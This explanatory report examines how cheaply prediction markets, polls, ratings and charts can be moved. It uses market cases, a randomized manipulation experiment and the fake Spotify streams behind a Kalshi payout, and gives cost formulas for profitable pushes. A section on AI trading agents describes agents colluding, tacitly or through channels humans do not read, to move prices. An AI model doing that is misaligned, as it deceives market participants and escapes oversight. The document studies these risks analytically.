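# Can AI agents cheaply move thin markets, polls and ratings?

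## What makes a public number easy to move, and what counts as coordination

People read market odds, opinion polls, review scores and popularity charts as signs of something they cannot see directly. Some of these numbers reflect very little activity. The CNN analyst Harry Enten cited odds from Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, when he discussed who would be the next Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Total trading in that market came to $16,000, which the odds alone do not show. The order books of similar-sized markets suggested that a few hundred dollars could shift such odds by ten percentage points, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai newspaper that relayed reporting by Bloomberg.

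Economists and pollsters use the word "indicator" for a published figure that people treat as a sign of something else. People use a poll result to judge the opinions of those who weren't polled, and a review average to judge the quality of a product they haven't bought yet. They rely on indicators because finding out for themselves would take far more work. Market odds also appeal to people because traders put money behind their opinions, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by trading against it. This appeal now extends well beyond traders. Fortune (2026) reported that before the 2026 midterms, US election administrators were discussing how to teach the public that market odds are not polls or vote counts.

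AI agents are programs, built on a language model or another learning system, that choose and carry out actions by themselves. They can trade, answer surveys, write reviews and vote. A group of them could move an indicator more cheaply if it is based on little trading or on few survey responses, reviews or votes. The possible remedies depend on why the agents acted alike.

### Prices from trades

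A prediction market trades contracts on events. freewritings.law's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if a particular candidate wins an election and $0 otherwise, so traders can read a price of $0.60 as a 60% chance. Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A buyer takes the cheapest offers first. Suppose the book holds 40 shares at 20 cents, 100 at 25 cents, 200 at 30 cents and some more at 38 cents. A buyer with $100 clears the first three levels for $93 and spends the rest at 38 cents, nearly doubling the last traded price. Traders use the term "price impact" for how far a trade of a given size moves the price.

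The alternative is an automated market maker, an algorithm that always quotes a price and raises it along a fixed curve as people buy. The sponsor's subsidy determines how steep the curve is. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the algorithm as a remedy for order books with too few offers. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book.

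### Thin numbers

An indicator is thin when it rests on so few trades, answers or votes that a small addition visibly changes it. Most prediction markets are thin. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races and found that 87% had traded less than $10,000. In 69% of the small markets that had a current order book, $100 would have moved the price by five cents or more. On Polymarket, 80% of the markets had 100 or fewer wallets. These are the pseudonymous accounts people use to trade there, and one trader can open several.

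The same pattern holds beyond elections. In *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026) counted about $41.3 billion of Polymarket trades across 764,000 events, and 1% of the events took 64% of the volume. The other events averaged roughly $20,000 each over their whole lives, and a typical one had much less because volume is very uneven among them too. Volume is also only a rough guide to how easily a price moves. Price impact depends on the offers in the order book at that moment, so a market that traded heavily last month can be thin now.

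If n ratings have a mean of m, then k new ratings of value r shift the mean by k(r − m)/(n + k). Five five-star reviews raise a product's average from 4.0 to 4.2 stars if it has 20 reviews, but by less than 0.003 stars if it has 2,000. The same formula applies to an unweighted poll if each answer counts as one or zero. In a poll of 500 people where 48% favor one side, 25 invented answers for that side raise its share to 50.5%, a majority.

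Rankings can be easy to move even when the vote totals are large, because an entry's position depends on its gap to the next entry. An entry with 9,990 votes needs only 11 more votes to pass one with 10,000.

### Moving the number, or moving the thing

A trader can change the odds on an election by buying heavily in a thinly traded contract, without any change in voter support. Early in 2026 Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the race for governor of California. A Polymarket user named Fine-Tributary then spent more than $44,000 on contracts that Mahan would win, and the price reached 96% while he was polling at about 4%, Bangkokbiznews reports. Some gap is normal, because the price reflects a chance of winning and a poll measures a share of voters. San José Spotlight found Mahan at 13% in a $4 million Kalshi pool when he was under 5% in three polls. But 96% was far above both. Other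 traders bought the opposite side and the price fell back, but not before the New York Post and the California Post had reported a surge of support.

Coverage like that might win a candidate donations or even votes, and the indicator would then change what it is supposed to measure. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective raises this possibility but does not claim to have measured the effect.

A manipulator can also tamper with the event instead of the market. If someone bribes a referee, the contract pays out correctly on a corrupt result. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". According to Mondaq's summary of a March 2026 advisory, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, singled out contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group.

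The settlement source, the published number that decides which side of a bet wins, lies between these two. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window higher than it began. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin itself just before the close, and a small loss on the Bitcoin may be worth taking for the payout. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close. When the contract was near even odds, so that a push could decide it, the jump was 3.9 times as large as in other windows. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, a side with a 90 to 100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time if the push ran against it, compared with 1% in normal windows.

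Dai and colleagues also identified 821 wallets that took $8.2 million in those windows and broke even in the rest. That sum calls for some caution because they chose the wallets by profit, and any group chosen that way will look skilled, so the order flow is better evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which from mid-month covered the last 60 seconds, and the late burst largely disappeared.

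### Honest trades also move prices

All trading moves prices, which is how a market collects information. Trading becomes manipulation when the trader's purpose is to move the price itself, for publicity or to benefit another bet. That purpose is hard to observe, so researchers look for signs of it. The most useful sign is reversion, the return of an indicator towards its earlier value. A price moved by real news should stay at its new level, while one moved by manipulation should drift back. In the near-even Bitcoin windows, about a quarter of the final move reversed within ten seconds.

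Reversion alone does not prove manipulation, because the price also falls back when an honest buyer is simply wrong. The decline in Mahan's odds does not show that Fine-Tributary meant to mislead anyone. Researchers therefore have to rule out innocent explanations one at a time. For the Bitcoin contract, the obvious one was hedging, in which a dealer who has sold the contract buys Bitcoin to offset the risk. Dai and colleagues reject it because a dealer would build up the hedge gradually over the five minutes, and would have almost nothing left to hedge once one side was nearly certain to win.

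The size of a bet is even weaker evidence. In 2024 a French trader known as Théo, who used four usernames, bet $30 million on Donald Trump's election and shifted Polymarket's odds. He said that his only aim was to make money, Fortune (2024) reported, and Polymarket's own inquiry concluded that he was acting on his personal view of the election, according to an earlier Fortune report (2024). Trump won, and Théo made about $40 million, Fortune (2024) reported after the vote.

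### Ten agents, one contract

Théo's accounts looked like four people who happened to agree. AI agents make that kind of ambiguity much easier to create. If ten AI trading agents, each with its own account, buy the same thinly traded contract within an hour and lift its price from 20 to 35 cents, four quite different arrangements could have produced that price record.

The ten may have a single operator, meaning one person or organisation that directs accounts that look independent. The agents don't need to exchange messages, because the plan is already in their instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, uses the term "singular governance" for cases where one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions. Evidence of a single operator comes from ownership records, such as deposits from one source, logins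 from one place, or winnings that end up in one wallet. An exchange that checks its customers' identities can see much of this, but an outsider reading a public blockchain sees only wallets and transfers and has to infer the rest.

Even if the agents have ten separate owners, they may have agreed to buy. That is explicit collusion, which means coordination reached by communicating, and the proof is in the messages. Sellers in one simulated market colluded much more when they could message each other, according to a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. But an investigator may not find or recognise the messages. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that agents may use channels no human reads, which would make it hard to detect collusion at all, let alone to say which kind it is.

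In tacit collusion, each party keeps to a pattern because it expects the others to punish a deviation, so they don't need to exchange messages. Here, each agent would keep buying, or refuse to sell, because it expects the other nine to dump their shares as soon as it deviates. Establishing this takes repeated dealings in which the agents respond to each other's moves, not one hour of purchases. The telling experiment is to make one agent deviate and see whether the rest punish it.

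Economists measure the effect of collusion by comparing the outcome with a competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can gain by changing only its own action. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents kept prices 22% above that benchmark. The excess fell to 7% when the agents had different data, and a language model paired with another type of learning algorithm did not sustain collusion.

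The law treats the two kinds of collusion very differently, because tacit collusion among people is often lawful. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that it is difficult and unstable, and that this assumption fails for AI agents. The paper also sets out the sceptics' reply that the experiments are stylised and that such collusion may not survive in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. The 7% figure gives the sceptics some support.

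Finally, the ten agents may reach the same conclusion because they run the same model and read the same headline. This is correlated behaviour, and it can occur without the agents communicating or responding to each other. It can move a price as much as a conspiracy can. Aldridge points out that markets can work well with naive traders as long as their errors are independent, and that agents running the same model may share their errors.

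To test for correlated behaviour, an investigator can rerun each agent alone on the same inputs. An agent that still buys without the other nine was not responding to them. Swapping the model or the news feed for half the group should then scatter the purchases. A single rerun is not enough, because frontier models are not fully repeatable. In one set of tests that Ren and colleagues describe, the models' repeatability ranged from 50 to 96%.

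Cases will not always fit neatly under one heading. A single operator may well run ten copies of one model, and those copies would pass the rerun test, so the ownership check has to come first. Profits do not show which heading applies either. Aldridge describes work by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms earned collusive profits through two mechanisms, threats of punishment and shared learning biases. Dou and colleagues call both collusion, but without a threat, the shared biases are closer to correlated behaviour, and a remedy aimed at agreements would miss them.

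### Cost, size, duration and evidence

We can compare attempts to move public numbers as different as a star rating and the numbers in a governor's race by what the shift cost, how large it was, how long it lasted, and what evidence there is of AI agents or coordination.

The cost of moving a market is easy to overstate. Fine-Tributary spent $44,000 on shares, but the true cost was only the part the trader didn't recover by selling them or holding them to the end. Money spent on fake reviews can't be recovered this way. The size of a shift also depends on context for its importance, since two points matter more when they turn a minority into a majority. How long a shift needs to last depends on when people use the number. Ten seconds was enough for the Bitcoin contract because it settled on the price at a single instant, whereas a review score has to hold up for as long as shoppers are looking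 at it.

Evidence of AI involvement is usually the weakest of the four. A wallet address does not reveal whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent placed the trade. Even when agents are known to be involved, Ren and colleagues rank the agents' own explanations as the weakest evidence and records from exchanges, brokers or blockchains as the strongest. In one study they survey, for example, the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its conduct still kept prices above the competitive level. Most of the research on collusion and herding that they cover took place in simulated markets, and none of it recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

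## Random trades in 817 prediction markets

Matt Mahan's odds jumped to 96% after a $44,000 push and then fell, but nobody could tell how much of the push's effect had worn off without knowing where the price would have stood otherwise. Researchers can get around this problem by pushing the price in some markets at random and leaving others alone. If the gap between the two groups is too large for chance, it must come from the pushes. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports such an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users can open a market on almost any question.

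Manifold has its own currency, mana, which sold at 100 mana per $1 during the experiment. Users couldn't turn mana back into dollars, but they could donate it to charity at the same rate, and the site ranked them by their earnings. These incentives seem to have been enough to produce sensible prices, since events priced at around 40% on Manifold happened about 40% of the time. Automated programs that look for mispriced contracts did much of the trading.

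### Up, down or nothing

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi assigned each market to one of three groups with equal probability. In the first group, they bought "yes" shares, which pay out if the event happens, until the price rose by five percentage points. In the second, they bought "no" shares until it fell by five points. They left the third group alone. They recorded each market's price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

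The researchers left out markets with fewer than ten traders, markets less than a week old and markets that would close within 30 days. To stretch their budget, they also left out markets that would have cost more than 200 mana, or about $2, to move by five points, so the results describe only markets that were cheap to move. The 556 pushes can't have cost more than about $1,100 in total. The average market had 27 traders, and only about 25 mana (25 cents) had changed hands there in the day before the push.

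Right after the trades, prices in the "up" and "down" groups were ten points apart. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after seven days (a 25% reversal), 6.9 after 30 days (31%) and 5.6 after 60 days (44%). By day 60, 46 of the markets had resolved, so the trades could no longer affect their prices. Without those markets, the day-60 gap was 5.9 points, a 41% reversal.

The 60-day estimate is the least precise. Its standard error is 1.35 points, so the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about three to eight points, but it is very unlikely to have been zero. The persistence surprised Rasooly and Rozzi, who had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of three points after one week and had not planned to look beyond 30 days.

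### What a push costs

Manifold uses an automated market maker, so anyone can calculate the cost of a push in advance. The market maker holds a reserve of y yes shares and a reserve of n no shares, and its price for a yes share is n/(n + y). A share pays one unit of currency if it turns out right, so one yes share and one no share together are always worth exactly one unit. When a trader spends x units on yes shares, the market maker converts the money into x shares of each kind and adds them to its reserves. It then gives the trader q yes shares, where q is the number that returns the product of the reserves to its old value:

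(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn

This is the constant-product rule. Manifold's own formula is a generalisation of it, and the two are identical for markets that open at 50%.

Suppose both reserves start at 1,000 shares. The price is then 0.50 and the product is 1,000,000. For a price of 0.55, the no reserve has to be 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times the yes reserve. Keeping the product at 1,000,000 then requires a no reserve of about 1,105.5 and a yes reserve of about 904.5. The trader therefore has to spend 105.5 units, which lifts the no reserve to 1,105.5, and gets 1,000 + 105.5 − 904.5 = 201 yes shares in return.

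If the true probability is 0.50, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is about 5 units. In a single market, the trader will either lose all 105.5 units or gain 95.5. But someone who pushes hundreds of unrelated markets, as an operator with many accounts could, should lose close to the average of about 5% of the money spent.

The cost grows in proportion to the reserves. With 10,000 shares on each side, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 1,055 units, and the expected loss is about 50. For larger price moves, the expected loss grows faster than the spending. In the original market, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 takes about 225 units, roughly twice as much as moving it to 0.55, but the expected loss is four times as large, at about 21 units.

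Holding the price there costs more, because other traders can profit by pushing it back. After the push to 0.55, a trader who believes in 0.50 can buy 201 no shares for 95.5 units. Those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so this trader expects to gain the 5 units that the manipulator expects to lose. That purchase returns the reserves to 1,000 each, so the manipulator has to spend another 105.5 units to restore the price of 0.55. After ten such rounds the manipulator has spent 1,055 units and expects to lose about 50.

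This would have been a much smaller problem in the experiment's average market. If a price of 0.55 falls back by a quarter of the push in a week, restoring it takes about 27 units. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade per market, and they think a real manipulator could do better with repeated bets of varying size.

### Which markets resisted

Some markets recovered much faster than others. Rasooly and Rozzi split the sample in half by several characteristics and compared how much of the price change from their trades had reversed in each half after seven days.

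| Characteristic | Reversion where high or present | Reversion elsewhere | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on another forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

All five differences point the same way, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The characteristics were also not randomly assigned, so a market with many traders may differ from a quiet one in other ways that make its price harder to move. Still, it makes sense that recent trading matters more than total volume, because someone has to be watching the market now to correct its price. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, prices reversed only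 37% of the push within a week.

People may be careless with play money, but Rasooly and Rozzi also tested markets in Sweepcash, a second currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Manifold introduced these markets in late 2024. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 of them up or down by four points, spending $15.72 per market on average and $175 on the most expensive one. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days, a reversion of 42%.

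This reversion is faster than in the mana markets, but the difference may come from activity rather than the currency. Among markets with any trading in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 51% with mana and 43% with Sweepcash. The follow-up was small and ended early because Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025. Still, prices in the redeemable currency did not return to their old level for at least six days.

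### Why prices come back only part of the way

Rasooly and Rozzi also modeled what happens after a manipulator moves the price. Each trader in the model has a fixed amount of money, dislikes risk and has a belief about the probability of the event. Traders buy "yes" shares if their belief is above the price and "no" shares if it is below. When a manipulator raises the price, the optimists hold fewer "yes" shares, which now cost more. The pessimists buy more "no" shares, and traders whose beliefs lie between the old and new prices switch from "yes" to "no". These trades pull the price down, but traders who dislike risk won't stake everything on a small advantage, so the pull weakens before the price is back where it started.

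In the basic simulation, 11 traders have 100 units each, their beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the market maker has the reserves from the example above. The push costs almost a tenth of the traders' combined wealth, and the price eventually recovers only 40% of the way.

The price recovers 40% of the way with 11 traders and 82% with 61, because the larger group has more money to correct it. With 11 traders, recovery rises to 52% if they all start out believing that the probability is 0.50.

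Prices recover less when traders learn from them. Traders may suspect that a price of 0.55 reflects something they don't know, and adjust their own belief towards it. In the model, the new belief is λ times the price plus (1 − λ) times the old belief. The recovery drops to 33% when λ is 0.4 and to 16% when λ is 0.8. When λ is 1, everyone accepts the new price and it never recovers. This may be why prices recovered more in markets that had a matching market on another forecasting site, since their traders had a second estimate to compare with.

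AI trading agents could therefore make markets either more or less robust. Agents with their own money and independent estimates would act like additional traders. But agents that use the market price as an input to their forecasts would behave like traders with a high λ and help preserve a price change made by a manipulator.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election betting market with a "whale", a trader with a lot of money and a biased view of the odds. The other bettors have different budgets and levels of expertise, receive noisy private information, and watch public opinion develop before the election. The whale moves the price in proportion to its share of all the money in the market, but only temporarily. The distortion is larger and lasts longer when the other bettors follow the herd and learn slowly.

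Learning seems to have a different role in the two models, since traders who learn from the price make the manipulation last in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, while quick learners shorten it in Smart and colleagues'. Herding is the closer match to a high λ. Only the whale's share of the money matters, so it should make no difference whether that money is in one account or a hundred. Splitting it among many agents would mainly help hide who is behind the buying or make the buying look like a consensus. However, both models are simulations, and Smart and colleagues' results depend on how they assume bettors behave.

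### The case that manipulation fails

Before this experiment, most researchers thought, with good evidence, that other traders would quickly undo any manipulation. In a much-cited 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase" (quoted in Rasooly and Rozzi).

In the 1990s, the economist Colin Camerer tested whether bets could move the odds at the racetrack. Racetracks pool all the bets and divide the money among the winners, so a horse's odds depend on its share of the pool. Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

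Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election. Both markets were part of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that the University of Iowa operates for research. Prices soon returned to their earlier levels. Rhode and Strumpf also studied the large election betting markets of the early 20th century, where politicians often bet on themselves to look stronger, and again found little lasting effect.

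In a laboratory market, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some participants extra if the price ended up high. The others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it had been without manipulators.

Hanson and Oprea argued in a 2009 paper that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Their model has a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and can allow for that. The rest of the manipulator's effect on the price is random noise, and informed traders make money by trading against it, at the manipulator's expense. More noise therefore makes information more valuable, so more people seek it out.

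The argument depends on the reward being large enough to attract someone. In the example with 1,000 shares on each side, the trader who corrects the price expects to gain 5 units, which was five cents on Manifold. Nobody will do research for five cents, and few people would even look at the market. The manipulator's expected loss is also the corrector's reward, so a small push in a thin market is cheap and lasts. Mahan's 96% was much closer to the situation that Hanson and Oprea describe. Anyone who doubted it could buy the other side for a few cents and win a dollar if they were right, and traders did buy it.

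This also explains much of the conflict between the older experiments and the newer one. Camerer withdrew his bets from the pool. His bettors had only minutes until the race and had probably seen many similar races, so they may have largely agreed on what the odds should be, as Rasooly and Rozzi point out. Rhode and Strumpf traded in prominent, widely watched markets, and 15 bets are too few to detect a modest long-term effect. Laboratory participants have little to do except trade, and the questions they trade on are often abstract, such as how many balls of each colour are in an urn. By contrast, most of Manifold's markets were quiet, and a five-point shift still left the price looking plausible.

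Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a tiny push can't do much, while a huge one looks suspicious and invites correction. They didn't test this, since all the pushes in each experiment were the same size. They also expect a given shift to last longer in a very large market, because undoing it takes more money. Their data show more reversion in markets with higher volume, but all of those markets were cheap to move, so the data don't settle what happens in very large ones.

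### Deep and thin election markets

Deep markets can be expensive to manipulate. Just before the 2024 election, Polymarket's presidential market had a total volume of $2.5 billion, and raising Kamala Harris's odds by one percentage point cost about $70,000, according to CoinDesk (2024).

Someone seems to have tried to move that market two months earlier. Polymarket had a side contract that paid out according to the main market's price on September 6, so a trader could win it by moving that price at the right moment. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reported allegations that wealthy traders had bought heavily in the main market to "steal a pot of $4 million" in the side market. The attempt failed, but Naked Capitalism's *A failed attempt at market manipulation* (2024) put the loss at only a few thousand dollars out of the millions wagered, because the traders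 could recover most of what they had spent. A failed attempt can therefore be cheap even in a deep market, for a trader with enough money to make it.

Congressional markets in 2026 were much thinner. In August, Bangkokbiznews claimed in a headline that a few hundred dollars on Polymarket could make someone look like the favourite. The claim almost certainly comes from Bloomberg News. The article credits Bloomberg for part of its reporting and discloses that Bloomberg's parent company supplies Polymarket and Kalshi data to clients, which a Thai newspaper would have little reason to mention otherwise.

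The article supports a narrower claim than its headline. The few hundred dollars is an estimate for small Kalshi markets, like the one on the next Speaker, and the article doesn't describe anyone placing such a bet. A ten-point shift creates a new favourite only if the race is already close. The person who made Mahan a favourite did it on Polymarket and spent more than a hundred times as much.

The estimate is credible because it fits the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's $100 test of small congressional markets. Both figures come from the standing offers in the order book at one moment, so they show the cost and size of the first jump but not how long it would last. The best available evidence on how long it would last comes from Manifold, where markets with 56 traders on average still kept well over half of the price change after a week. Many of the 2026 election markets had a similar number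 of participants.

People had bet $133 million on the congressional races by August 10, compared with $92 million in the entire 2024 cycle, but exchanges had opened sixteen times as many markets. On Kalshi, 95% of the money was in 50 of the 470 races. Many of the new markets were on turnout, endorsements or the margin of victory, where there may be no poll to compare the price with. Volume can also overstate independent trading, because it includes wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners.

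On Polymarket, the top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the trading volume on congressional races, and the ten largest had bet on 91% of the races. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective could not tell whether these ten were skilled forecasters, rich gamblers or bots. None of these cases contains direct evidence of AI agents. Rasooly and Rozzi chose their own trades, and nobody has shown that Fine-Tributary was not a person.

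Motives are just as hard to establish. In August the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that a Polymarket account called 25xp had bet about $40,000 on Benjamin Netanyahu remaining prime minister, and suggested that the aim might be to influence the odds, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). But the account had reportedly made $200,000 on a correct bet about a ceasefire between the US and Iran, so its owner could simply have been gambling the winnings. Candidates still bet on themselves, too. According to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026), Kalshi fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican running for Congress in North Carolina, and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race, though that doesn't show that she wanted to move the price.

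Kalshi gives the traditional response to worries about manipulation, that traders who bet on the correct outcome keep the odds in check. It also points out that events with a 60% chance on its exchange happen nearly 60% of the time. That is an average over many markets, so it doesn't show that any particular market is hard to move. Manifold's prices were also well calibrated, and a $2 bet could still distort them for weeks.

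### Odds as news

A distorted price does more harm if it reaches people who don't trade. Fortune (2026) describes Kalshi as CNN's "official prediction markets partner", and commentators on the CNN segment "The Odds" often use its prices to predict how candidates will do. Bangkokbiznews reports that CNBC and Fox News have also cited market odds, and that some broadcasters show them live on screen. *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi also paid influencers to post the odds and published their own race "projections" on social media.

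While running for governor of California, Eric Swalwell posted a Kalshi chart that showed him in the lead and told an audience that his campaign was ahead in every poll and prediction market. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* cites this as an example of odds becoming campaign material, but does not suggest that anyone manipulated them.

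Rothschild and Sethi (2015) had already noticed that the more the public trusts market forecasts, the more a rich partisan gains by distorting them, since a favorable price can keep donors and supporters from giving up. When a broadcaster quotes a thin market, moving the price becomes more valuable but no more expensive.

Prices can also mislead without any manipulation. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that in August 2026 both exchanges gave Francesca Hong overwhelming odds of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, which she lost. The polls had also been far off, so the traders may have believed them.

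Polls predicted the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June better than the markets did. Before the vote, both exchanges favoured Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, to finish second and reach the runoff. The largest polls of likely voters had him third, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026), and he finished third. Influencers then cited the odds as evidence that officials had stolen the election from him, and some of their posts were labelled as paid partnerships. Kalshi later told its paid partners not to question official vote counts.

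## Fake streams and a bet on the Spotify chart

A trader who pushes a market's price should expect to lose a little money, because the push doesn't make the event any more likely. A trader who can change the data used to settle the bet has better prospects, because the bet then pays. At the end of June 2026, half a million fake plays lifted a song to the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify later removed the plays, but Kalshi had already paid the people who bet on the song.

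### From fourth place to first and back

Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" first appeared on a 2024 mixtape. New listeners discovered it on TikTok, and Columbia Records released it to US pop radio in April 2026. The song then spent weeks in the top five of the daily chart without reaching first place.

Kalshi had a contract called "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?", according to Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans*. Traders had traded about $3 million on it. Some reports, including Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity*, describe it as a bet on the month's most-streamed song. A song could win the contract Garbage Day describes by leading for one day, whereas a bet on the whole month would depend on 30 days of listening. Kalshi paid out on a song that had led for a single day, which fits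 Garbage Day's description better.

The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that in the last week of June, traders gave Todd a chance of about 2.5%. Between Sunday, June 28, and Monday, June 29, plays of "Earrings" rose by almost 70%, and the song went from fourth place to first. The increase was about half a million plays, nearly all from the US. These figures imply roughly 700,000 plays on Sunday and 1.2 million on Monday.

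The next day, Caleb Davies called the jump "blatant fraud" on X. Davies is a trader who has made more than $1 million on Kalshi and Polymarket and follows the music charts closely. He then calculated that the jump was an "11.24 sigma event", with a chance of one in 77 octillion. That figure is correct for a jump of 11.24 standard deviations in a normal distribution, but daily changes in plays are unlikely to follow one, because a viral video can multiply a song's audience overnight. An innocent jump was therefore much more likely than he calculated. Davies was still right to suspect fraud. On Wednesday, July 1, Spotify removed more than 500,000 plays that it considered artificial, and "Earrings" fell back to fourth.

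By then Kalshi had paid out. A contract bought at 2.5 cents returns 40 times the stake, though The Next Web puts the return at about 20 times and Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* at about 30. The lower figures would make sense for someone who bought many contracts and drove up the price. At an average price of five cents, for example, the return is 20 times the stake.

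### What nobody has established

Complete Music Update reports that Spotify confirmed the plays were artificial and said it pays no royalties on them, but did not say who was behind them. Spotify asked Kalshi and Polymarket to remove its logo and to make clear that they are not its partners. A source at Spotify told The Hollywood Reporter that the company would add checks before publishing its charts.

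Kalshi said in early July that it was in touch with Spotify and "actively investigating". *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, had told Davies that only Spotify could confirm whether anyone had used bots. DeNault also suggested that Kalshi's traders might just have been copying traders on Polymarket. Davies answered that this was impossible because Polymarket's market on the same chart did not offer Todd.

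This evidence doesn't show who bought or produced the fake plays, or whether that person held the Kalshi contract. Gil found no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders, so The Fader's headline, *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026), is too strong. People also fake plays to collect royalties, sell promotion services or influence Spotify's recommendations. Nothing suggests that Todd or his label took part.

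There is no evidence of an AI agent either. Spotify concluded that bots had generated many of the plays, but a simple script can do that. The cost of the plays is also unknown. The clearest facts are that the shift was three chart places and lasted about two days, which was long enough for the payout.

### When a push pays

Even if nobody rigged "Earrings" for the bet, we can work out when such a scheme would make money. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, points to three things: how much the fake activity raises the chance of winning, how much the bet pays, and what the operation costs, including the risk of being caught. As a formula, the push pays if

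(p₁ − p₀) × N > C + q × F

Here N is the payout if the bet wins, p₀ is the chance of winning without the push, and p₁ is the chance with it. C is the cost of the fake activity, q is the probability of a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty. If the trader paid a fair price for the contracts, the price needs no separate term because it equals p₀N, their expected payout without the push. A trader who paid more has to add the excess to the cost.

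Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay $40,000 if a song is first on the chart on the last day of the month. The numbers here are invented. Without fake plays, the song has a 5% chance of being first. It is 300,000 plays behind the leader, and fake plays cost two cents each, so closing the gap costs $6,000. If the fake plays stay in the chart's count until the contracts settle, the song has an 80% chance of being first. If the platform removes them before then, the chance goes back to 5%.

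If the plays survive in 80% of cases, the overall chance is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 5% = 65%. The push adds 60 percentage points, worth $24,000. The trader also has a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 penalty, or $10,000 on average. That brings the expected cost of the push to $16,000, which is $8,000 less than the gain.

| Change to the invented example | Expected gain | Cost of plays | Expected penalty | Result |
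|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | +$8,000 |
| The song is only 50,000 plays behind | $24,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | +$13,000 |
| The song has to lead for ten days | $24,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | −$46,000 |
| The platform removes the plays in time in 80% of cases | $6,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| The chance of a penalty is 30% | $24,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 | −$12,000 |

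Pushing a song to first place with fake streams is cheaper when the contest is close, because real listeners supply most of the plays. But a close contest usually also means the song has a better chance of winning without help, so the push adds less to its chances. The ideal target is therefore close to the top but still a long shot in the market. "Earrings" was in fourth place at 2.5 cents, which may have been a fair price for the chance that real listeners would lift it to first in the few days left.

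A fixed deadline lets the trader spend the whole budget on one day of fake plays. If the contract depended on the month's total plays, that day's fake plays would make up only a small part of the total.

The slower the correction, the more likely the fake plays are to still count at the payout. In the example, the push breaks even when they still count about 53% of the time. Spotify corrected its chart within about two days, so Kalshi could have avoided paying on the false result by waiting until Thursday, if its rules had let it use the corrected chart.

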